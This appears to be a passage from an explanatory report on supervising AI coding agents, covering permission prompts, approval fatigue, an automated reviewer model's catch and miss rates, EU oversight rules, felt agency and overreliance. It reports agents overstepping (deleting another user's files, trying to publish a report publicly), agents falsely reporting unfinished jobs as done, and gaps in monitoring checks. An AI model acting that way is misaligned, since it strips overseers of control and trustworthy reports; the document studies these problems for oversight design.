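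*Hedwig* (2026), a project on supervising coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users, 12 of whom worried about losing their understanding of their own code. The users also didn't want constant interruptions, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. These check-ins give people regular chances to catch up, provided the milestones come before irreversible actions.

The agent could prepare all 40 refunds, show Ana the first three, and hold the payments until four o'clock. She would probably notice the postage before any money left the account. But this is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so the payments go out at four if she is still in a meeting.

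## Approving each action: what permission prompts catch and miss

Instead of paying the refunds at a set time, Ana's agent could use permission prompts, asking her to allow a particular action and waiting for her answer. The prompts protect her only if she can tell a harmful action from a harmless one and is still paying attention when a harmful one comes up.

### What a click on "approve" covers

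Suppose Ana asks a coding agent to delete old customer files from the shop's computer. The agent writes a program to find and delete them, then proposes a command to run it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an agent in Claude Code's Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

Ana sees one line, "python3 cleanup.py", which names the program but not the files it will delete. In a similar example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Some give no details at all, which leaves users "essentially guessing". Feng and colleagues add that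 an agent might subtly nudge people towards approval.

To judge the request, Ana would need to know which files the program deletes, which she could learn from the code, and whether the shop has copies, which she could learn from the backups. She would also have to decide whether those files are the ones she meant by "old", and only she can decide that.

Once a user approves a program, it runs, even if it deletes many files. Claude Code also lets users click "don't ask again", which turns one approval into a standing rule. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had done this for shell commands or had at some point turned prompts off altogether.

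Refusals can be ambiguous too. If Ana clicks "no", her answer doesn't show whether she objects to this program or to deleting the files at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting people say which they mean, drawing on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. It also advises against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may just be tired of answering.

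### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions in a row. An interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

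The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. The figure for plans is hard to compare with this rate, because a plan is a draft and users may reject it to ask for changes. But the figure for plans does show that users don't agree to everything Claude proposes.

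Developers' own accounts are more direct evidence. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about prompts, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they looked more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges.

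Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't necessarily review the agents' actions as carefully. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among other developers, the share was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, tended to review more closely. The researchers suggest that a diff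 gives people something concrete to check.

Problems with user review have contributed to real damage. They played a part in 105 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the permission prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Surveys can't show how often people miss a harmful request, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured.

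They stopped the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and this automated check blocked 89%. The published counts are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
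| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgment to the automated check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943 (89.0% to 89.6%). Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it let through. If the testers and the check had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the check's 116 misses instead of six. The commands that the check missed therefore seem to have been harder for testers to spot too, which made the testers a poor backup.

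Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

These figures warrant caution, partly because Anthropic sells the product and used the experiment to justify changing how it works. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than many real mistakes, so the test may overstate how well both the people and the check would catch those mistakes.

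The experiment also provides little evidence about how often the check blocks safe actions, since a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real work and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

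### What the user knows and the check doesn't

Automated checks performed much worse in independent tests. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave 128 software operations tasks to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checks approved 54% of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed and blocked 37% of the permitted ones. The corresponding figures were 93% and 10% for Codex, and 80% and 31% for Qwen Code.

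The main cause was missing information. In 132 of the 143 cases where an agent overstepped, it broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting another user's files, and the check approves the action.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and ran each check again on the same actions. The first column for each kind of error comes from a repeat test of the original requests, so it differs slightly from the figures above.

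| Product | Overstepping actions approved, original request | Same, with limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Same, with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model for the check didn't reliably reduce the number of misses. The number didn't fall with Codex or Qwen Code. With Claude Code it fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, and Claude Code blocks the action when that happens.

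These results are compatible with Anthropic's 89%, because the two studies tested different kinds of mistake. A model can recognise from the command that wiping a live database is dangerous in almost any project, but deleting a colleague's files may be wrong only because of what the user meant. No automated check can reliably apply a rule it hasn't been given, whereas a user answering a permission prompt may know the rule without having written it down. Anthropic's experiment could hardly measure this advantage, because the testers had no projects of their own to protect.

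People can do better than 13.6% when requests are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Each request described the action in plain language. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven that went beyond the task.

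This was an easier test in some ways, since over a third of the actions were unwanted and people saw only 18 requests. Participants also let through actions that some users might welcome, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people in this group allowed. But 12 of the 34 also let the assistant read private messages it had no reason to open for the task.

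### Automated review becomes the default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

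In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without the second model's approval, because users can review the edits afterwards. The second model checks most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because these might sway its decision.

A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about whether to block it. The agent usually responds to a block by looking for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

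When the second model misses a dangerous action, it has usually recognised the danger but misread what the user agreed to. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). That request doesn't permit Claude to overwrite the project's history, but the second model may treat it as if it did.

The case for the new default is that many people were not reviewing actions anyway. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with prompts turned off, and almost any check is better than none. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weak evidence, since flagged sessions aren't typical and the people who chose auto mode may have had different habits or tasks.

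The main objection is that the user now delegates the checking as well as the work. Anthropic supplies the agent, the check and the default setting, and users have to look up what the check approved if they want to know. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that the agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or automated review that users could barely see or control. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking even when it was set to "Needs approval".

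How much control auto mode takes from users depends on how they handled permission requests before. Those who clicked "approve" by reflex lose little, but those who read each request lose a chance to stop mistakes, and Anthropic admits that for them auto mode is "arguably a regression". They can switch back to approving actions themselves, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But defaults matter most for people who never open the settings, and those people are probably the least likely to write down the limits the check relies on.

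### Reviewing plans, irreversible actions and finished work

People could instead approve a plan before the agent starts. Users already seem willing to challenge plans. Park and colleagues describe developers who had several agents work on the same plan and used the agents' disagreements to find gaps.

A plan is also a good place to state limits. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with the limits written into the requests, none of the three agents proposed an action outside them. This is the most encouraging result for any of these methods, but the researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answers, whereas Ana would have to think of them herself.

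Approving a plan offers less protection when something unexpected happens. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this, but someone who had approved a plan to "upload the report" would have had no warning. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that even experienced developers may assume an agent will do what its plan describes.

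Another option is to ask only about actions that people can't undo. These made up 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's earlier sample, so users would see far fewer prompts. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of the developers they surveyed wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. But just two of the 21 experienced users in the *Hedwig* survey wanted check-ins only for risky or unexpected events.

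The system also has to recognise which actions matter. Yan built a program that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, the program failed to block 14% of the tools the ban should have covered.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers either. A second group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Yan's design can't identify the cause of this difference, but writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risky cases.

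The third alternative is to let the agent finish and then have people review its work. About half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents already do this. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the agent complete one logical unit of work and show all its changes together, so that people can judge related actions as a group. But a review afterwards comes too late to prevent actions that people can't undo.

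Reviewers also need something more reliable than the agent's own summary. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said agents often reported jobs as finished when parts were missing or broken, but only 20% kept or checked logs of what their agents did.

Each method catches mistakes that the others miss, so combining them makes sense. For the cleanup, Ana could approve a plan that allows the agent to remove only customer files from before 2020, which would give the automated check a clear limit to apply. The agent could move the files to a separate folder, show her the list, and ask once before deleting them permanently.

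### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets out what human oversight should involve for high-risk AI, which includes certain systems used in hiring and medical devices. It doesn't require a person to approve every action. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

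- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

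Article 14 of the EU's AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives both dates. An agent isn't high-risk just because it can act on its own, so Article 14 probably won't cover most everyday use of Claude Code.

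Even where Article 14 applies, being aware of automation bias may do little to prevent it. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of problems with agents were no more careful about approving actions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents wears down the skills it requires. They also point out that governance rules include little about whether people can realistically do what the rules require. They suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer notices, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A hospital or employer could test its own staff this way before relying on their approval as a safeguard.

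## Whose action is it? Feeling in control and acting together

Suppose Ana approves the cleanup program without reading it, and it deletes files the shop needs. She could have stopped it, so she had some control. She may still feel that the agent, not she, deleted the files. Her employer will probably hold her responsible because she approved the program.

The word "agency" can blur three separate questions: whether someone controls an outcome, whether they feel that they do, and whether they are responsible for it. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) reviewed how researchers in human-computer interaction use the word. Some mean the experience of causing an outcome, and others mean a person's real influence on a situation.

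People can feel more or less in control than they are. In *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, Coyle, Moore and colleagues mention that people bet more when they start a gamble themselves, although the odds are the same. People using a Ouija board move the pointer themselves but feel less in control of it than they are.

### How researchers measure the sense of agency

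The sense of agency is the experience of causing an action and its effects. Psychologists distinguish the feeling of agency, which accompanies an action, from the judgement of agency, which people make when they think back on it. Researchers measure the judgement by asking people to rate how much they caused something. The feeling is harder to ask about because people barely notice it until something goes wrong, such as when a cursor stops following the mouse.

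The usual indirect measure of feeling in control is intentional binding, in which people judge a voluntary action and its effect to be closer together in time than they were. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002), nine people watched a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds. In some trials they pressed a key whenever they liked and reported where the hand had been at that moment. In others they reported where it had been when they heard a tone. The key press and the tone each occurred alone in some trials, while in others the press caused the tone a quarter of a second later.

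This table applies their average errors to a single key press, three seconds into a trial. Times are in milliseconds.

| | Actual time | Judged time when it happened alone | Judged time when the press caused the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | 3,000 | 3,006 | 3,021 |
| Tone | 3,250 | 3,265 | 3,219 |
| Gap between them | 250 | 259 | 198 |

When the press caused the tone, people judged that the press came 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier than when each happened alone. The two shifts add up to a binding effect of 61 milliseconds. In another condition, a magnetic pulse to the brain made the person's hand twitch, and the tone followed. The gap between twitch and tone then seemed 58 milliseconds longer. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain links intentional actions to their effects.

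Watching a clock is impractical when people also have to look at a screen, so in computer experiments researchers often ask them to estimate the time between an action and its effect instead. This is quicker but doesn't show whether the action or the effect seemed to shift in time.

### Agency or just cause and effect?

Critics argue that people may perceive any two events as closer together in time if they believe one caused the other, whether or not they intended the first. The comparison with the twitch can't settle this because, as *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* points out, a perceived lack of causation could also explain why the gap seemed longer. People have little reason to think that a sudden twitch caused a tone.

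Later experiments made the conditions more alike. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) describes one in which volunteers saw a hand press a button and felt the press on their own finger, but didn't move. The researchers found no sign that binding was weaker than when people pressed the button themselves. Kong, Vernet and Farnè report a similar result from their own virtual-reality experiment in *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026). To participants, the gap seemed about as short when an experimenter pushed their finger down as when they pressed the button themselves. It seemed longer when they only watched a light bulb appear and then turn on.

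*Motor beta oscillations contribute to the temporal binding effect* provides some evidence on the other side. In brain recordings from 28 people, rhythms related to movement predicted how strong the binding would be from one trial to the next. This suggests that preparing a movement contributes to binding, but it doesn't show that binding measures how much control people feel.

*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) compared binding with people's ratings of their own agency. In the study, 46 students used motorised arms to press virtual buttons alone, with another student or with a computer. The computer picked a button at random and pulled the student's hand towards it. On a scale from −3 to +3, students rated their agency at 2.57 when acting alone, 0.24 with a human partner and −2.24 with the computer. Yet their average estimates of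 the delay before the tone did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

Binding in the computer condition did not stand out, which suggests that binding is not a reliable measure of felt agency. But when students worked in pairs, those who reported more agency also showed stronger binding, and they tended to lead the movement. Binding is therefore a clue to how much control people feel, but it needs support from other evidence.

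### How much help before the feeling fades?

Coyle and colleagues were among the first to use binding to study computer use. In one experiment, 18 people caused a beep either by pressing a button or by tapping their own arm. Binding averaged 43 milliseconds with the button and 109 with the arm. Both actions gave people the same control over the beep, so binding does not measure control itself.

In a second experiment, 24 people moved a mouse to one of two targets. The computer helped by pulling the cursor towards the nearest target, with four levels of assistance. Hitting the target caused a beep, and people estimated the delay between the hit and the beep. A negative number in this table means they judged the delay to be shorter than it was.

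| Assistance | What the computer did | Average error in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | −16.8 |
| Mild | Pulled the cursor slightly while the person moved the mouse | −16.3 |
| Medium | Pulled harder while the person moved the mouse | +9.9 |
| High | Carried the cursor to the target even if the person stopped moving | +4.5 |

Mild help made almost no difference, although people's comments suggest they noticed it. The only significant change between neighbouring levels was from mild to medium help. Coyle and colleagues suggest there may be a tipping point, below which a computer can help without making people feel less in control.

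That idea is attractive for designers, but one mouse task with four levels of help is little evidence for it. The experiment also had no condition with involuntary movements, and Kong and colleagues argue that an error in estimating time counts as binding only when researchers compare it with such a baseline. The difference between mild and medium help could come from a loss of felt control, or from stronger help making the cursor's movements harder to predict.

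*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reviews two related experiments. In a flight simulator, people judged the delay between a command and its result to be longer (weaker binding) as the computer took over more of the task. In the other experiment, people aimed at targets with a joystick that gave them varying amounts of control. Less control went with weaker binding when they missed, but not when they hit the target. Losing control over the steps may bother people less when they get the result they wanted.

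These results may not carry over to an AI agent that works for an hour. Limerick and colleagues warn that binding may be less useful for longer tasks, because researchers have mostly studied it over delays of less than a second. Whether Ana feels at the end of the afternoon that she produced the report probably depends much more on what she remembers and understands of the work.

### When people instruct a computer to act

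*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026; preprint dated 6 October) comes closer to delegation. In its two online experiments, a person gives an instruction, the computer announces an action in a synthetic voice, and then something moves on the screen.

The analysis of the first experiment included 35 people. They pressed either an arrow key, which set the direction, or the space bar, which left the computer to choose one at random. The key press caused a beep, then the computer spoke a direction and a square moved that way. After each trial, people estimated one of the three time gaps between these events. They underestimated the gap between the key press and the beep, were about right on the gap between the beep and the voice, and overestimated the gap between the voice and the movement. The kind of key they pressed made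 no difference to their estimates.

Didion and colleagues worried that the beep was an unnatural extra step and that participants had no reason to care where the square went. In the second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, they removed the beep and turned the task into a game in which a ghost moved left or right, gaining or losing ten points. People who could choose the direction chose the one that gained points in over 99% of trials, so they were evidently paying attention.

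Again, they underestimated the gap between their key press and the computer's voice, by about 42 milliseconds on average. They showed no binding between the voice and the ghost's movement. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's immediate response but not over the final outcome. Choosing the direction didn't change this.

It did change what people said. After each set of 18 trials, they rated how much they had caused the ghost's movement, from 0 to 4. They mostly gave high ratings when they had used the arrow keys and low ratings when they had used the space bar, whether they had won or lost points. People could therefore judge that they had caused an outcome even when the timing measure showed no feeling of having caused it.

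The evidence that the feeling was missing is weaker. Neither experiment had an involuntary condition for comparison. The final gap also ran from the computer's voice to the movement, so it didn't begin with anything the participant did. No participant estimated the whole time from their own key press to the movement, which would have been a more natural test of whether they felt they had caused it.

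There is also a statistical problem with treating zero as the absence of binding. Didion and colleagues adjusted the estimates for the length of each gap, using a method that normally makes the remaining errors average zero across all trials, so if one kind of gap comes out below zero, another has to come out above it. The results still show that the first gap seemed shorter relative to the last one, and the unadjusted estimates in the first experiment followed a similar pattern.

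The ratings are more convincing, but they don't show that detailed instructions make people feel more responsible. People who pressed an arrow key decided where the ghost went, while the computer decided for those who pressed the space bar, so their ratings may just have been accurate. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test a vague request that the computer carries out exactly as the person wanted. For example, if Ana asks for "a hotel in Chicago" and the agent books the one she would have picked, researchers could ask her whether she chose it.

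Didion and colleagues recommend designs that make people stop and think about their responsibility before they give an instruction. They didn't test any such designs, and permission prompts are a discouraging precedent, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Didion and colleagues also acknowledge that we may learn little about giving work to a personal agent from people pressing keys in a simple game.

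People who give orders to other people may have a similar experience. Didion and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which one person's key press signalled a second person to press another key, and neither person showed binding for the final effect. But someone who orders another person to act can be responsible for the result even if it feels remote, and the same should apply to someone who instructs a machine.

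### What it takes to act together

Writers on AI sometimes use "shared agency" for work that a person and an assistant do together. Shared agency means that two parties pursue one goal with plans that fit together. The best-known account comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who wanted to explain how people acting together differ from people merely acting side by side.

In one of his examples, two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all red and the other all blue. They share a goal, but their plans for reaching it can't both succeed. The plans don't have to be identical, and one painter can leave the choice of brushes to the other.

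Suppose Ana and an agent are writing a report on late deliveries. This table applies four of Bratman's conditions to them.

| Condition | What it requires here | Does the agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends the joint activity | Ana and the agent each intend that they write the report together | Disputed |
| Their sub-plans mesh | Ana's plan to blame the courier is compatible with the agent's outline | Often, especially if she sees the outline first |
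| Each responds to the other | If Ana corrects a figure, the agent revises the conclusion, and she adjusts to its changes too | Usually, as long as Ana takes part |
| All this is common knowledge | Each knows what the other intends, and knows that the other knows | Only partly |

The computer in Woolford and Suzuki's experiment failed the third condition because it never changed its target, whatever the student did. A current AI agent can do much better because it can revise a draft in response to almost any comment.

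Whether an agent can intend anything depends on what an intention is. Bratman describes intentions largely by their role in planning. They settle a course of action, guide later, smaller decisions, and rule out conflicting options. An agent that writes an outline, works through it and rejects material that doesn't fit behaves in much the same way. Someone who accepts this as enough for intention doesn't need to show that the agent is conscious.

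But Bratman's condition also requires each party to intend that they produce the report together. If Ana went home halfway through, a person who had agreed to write it with her would probably ask where she had gone, while many agents would finish it without her. This suggests that such an agent's goal was a finished report, and that her participation was only a means to it.

Common knowledge is also hard to establish. Suppose the agent decides that "late" means more than three days late and doesn't tell Ana, who meant any delay. She then wrongly believes they are following the same plan. The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested made similar choices without saying so. An agent can reduce the problem by stating its assumptions, but Ana still has to read them.

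Whether a person and an agent are acting together depends as much on how they work as on what the agent is like. Ana and the agent come fairly close to Bratman's account of acting together if she edits the draft alongside it. But if she types one sentence and leaves the rest to the agent, she has delegated the job, just as she would have if she had given it to a person.

### Partner or tool?

In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) review 134 papers and describe AI as moving from a tool for fixed tasks to a partner in creative work. They base this on the systems' ability to take the initiative, contribute ideas and respond to feedback, which means a designer has to consider how the user and the system will divide decisions. This is a good reason to study the interaction as a collaboration, but it doesn't show that the AI shares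 an intention with the user. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave that question to philosophers and write of the "apparent agency" that people perceive in machines.

Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* about devices that move people's limbs, such as powered exoskeletons. They regard these devices as "co-acting with users" because the devices can constrain and redirect what people do. But a speed bump also constrains what a driver does without acting together with the driver, so shaping an action is not enough to make a machine a participant in it.

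People who prefer the word "tool" are often more concerned about responsibility than about what intention is. Shneiderman feared in 1997 that talk of intelligent agents would let people escape blame, and the way modern assistants talk gives people more opportunity to do so. If an assistant writes "we've finished our report", Ana may find it easier to treat a false accusation against the courier as the assistant's mistake. Woolford and Suzuki cite research suggesting that people's feeling of shared agency with an artificial partner can depend on whether it is presented as having intentions. That makes the worry plausible, but it doesn't show that people take less responsibility as a result.

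*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that an AI system can work towards shared goals and have some degree of agency, but that "the co-pilot is not the pilot", meaning that the human directs the work and keeps final responsibility.

The co-pilot comparison has one clear advantage over calling the system a tool, because a good co-pilot speaks up. The essay cites the deadliest accident in aviation history, the 1977 Tenerife airport disaster, which happened partly because junior crew members were reluctant to challenge their captain. Similarly, an assistant is more useful to Ana if it tells her that her evidence against the courier is weak than if it writes whatever she asks.

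But a human co-pilot also answers for mistakes and can lose a licence over them. An AI co-pilot can't be punished or made to pay compensation, so the comparison gives it a colleague's role without the accountability. If the human takes all the blame, the designers may avoid their share. The essay also warns that people are often blamed when badly designed systems fail.

Even if an agent met all of Bratman's conditions, we would still have to decide who should answer for the report. Responsibility depends partly on what each person could know and change. Ana should answer for an accusation she read and sent. But if the agent invented a delivery record and presented it as coming from the courier's database, much of the responsibility belongs to the company that built the agent.

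## Trust and overreliance on wrong answers

Suppose the agent did invent that delivery record, and Ana is reading the draft report. A ten-minute call to the courier would expose the mistake, but she can't call about every figure. Whether she checks this one depends largely on how much she trusts the agent.

### Trust that matches reliability

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what a system can do. A designer who only tries to increase users' trust in an assistant may therefore make their results worse. Zhu and colleagues recommend telling users what an agent can and can't do before they first use it, so they start with realistic expectations.

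A user whose overall level of trust is right can still trust a system too little on some tasks and too much on others. Suppose Ana's agent is right about 95% of delivery dates but only 60% of the reasons for delays. If she trusts it moderately on everything, she will waste time checking dates and accept wrong explanations. Lee and See also wanted trust to be specific, so that users trust a system more on the things it does well than on the things it does badly.

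How much people say they trust an AI only roughly predicts how much they will rely on it. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often, but their scores explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. To measure reliance, researchers therefore have to observe people making decisions.

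### How researchers measure overreliance

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out two measures that Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023:

- **Relative AI reliance:** Of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
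- **Relative self-reliance:** Of the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

A low score on the first measure means underreliance, and a low score on the second means overreliance.

Suppose a person working alone gets 70 of 100 questions right and the AI gets 80. If their errors are independent, the AI is right on 80% of the person's 70 correct answers, so both are right on 56 questions. The other rows of this table are calculated in the same way. The person switches to the AI's answer in 75% of the cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own answer in 50% of the cases where only they are right.

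| First answers | Questions | What the person does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | Keeps the answer | 56 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 24 | Switches in 75% | 18 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 14 | Holds firm in 50% | 7 |
| Both wrong | 6 | Stays wrong | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **81** |

Together, the person and the AI get 81 questions right, only one more than the 80 they would have got if the person had accepted every answer from the AI. Someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would have got 94. The person lost six questions by rejecting good advice and seven by accepting bad advice.

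The example assumes that the person and the AI make independent errors, but a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Suppose both are wrong on 15 questions instead of six, while their separate scores stay at 70 and 80. Each then has fewer chances to correct the other. With the same habits, the pair gets about 79, which is worse than the AI alone. Even if the person always chose the right answer when either of them had it, the pair would get only 85.

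The example also assumes that people never reach the right answer when their first answer and the AI's are both wrong, that they never abandon a right answer the AI shares, and that every mistake is equally harmful. Most importantly, it assumes that the person answers first. Someone who goes straight to a chatbot has no earlier answer to keep, so experiments of this kind may understate overreliance in everyday use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, reports little research on how valid they are across different fields.

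### Two reviews of human-AI pairs

Real human-AI pairs have tended to resemble the second version of the example. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23. In one experiment cited in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the pair 69% and people alone 55%.

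According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), how well a person and an AI performed together depended heavily on which of them was better alone. Pairs did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone when the person was the stronger partner, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was. Pairs also tended to do worse than the stronger partner at making decisions and better at creating content. A person who is better than the AI can perhaps tell more easily when its advice is worth taking.

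Most of those experiments used older AI that didn't generate text. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss, which might have meant the problem was disappearing.

A newer review suggests that it wasn't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

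This second figure is less certain than the first because it rests on only 171 comparisons from 54 experiments. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. The method also puts the pair at a slight disadvantage, because it picks the winner after seeing both scores, and luck will sometimes have helped the winner. The agents may have misread some papers too, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Still, the pattern is hard to dismiss because two reviews with almost no studies in common found it.

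Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. For the report on late deliveries, the agent would compile the dates and Ana would decide what to conclude about the courier, which would leave her fewer of the agent's conclusions to check.

### Cognitive surrender

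Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over one part of a task, such as a sum, and keeps thinking about the rest.

Researchers tested 1,372 people with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Most participants could consult GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, at random, with a short explanation either way.

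The table shows how often people answered correctly in two of the three experiments. It includes questions on which they could have asked the AI but didn't.

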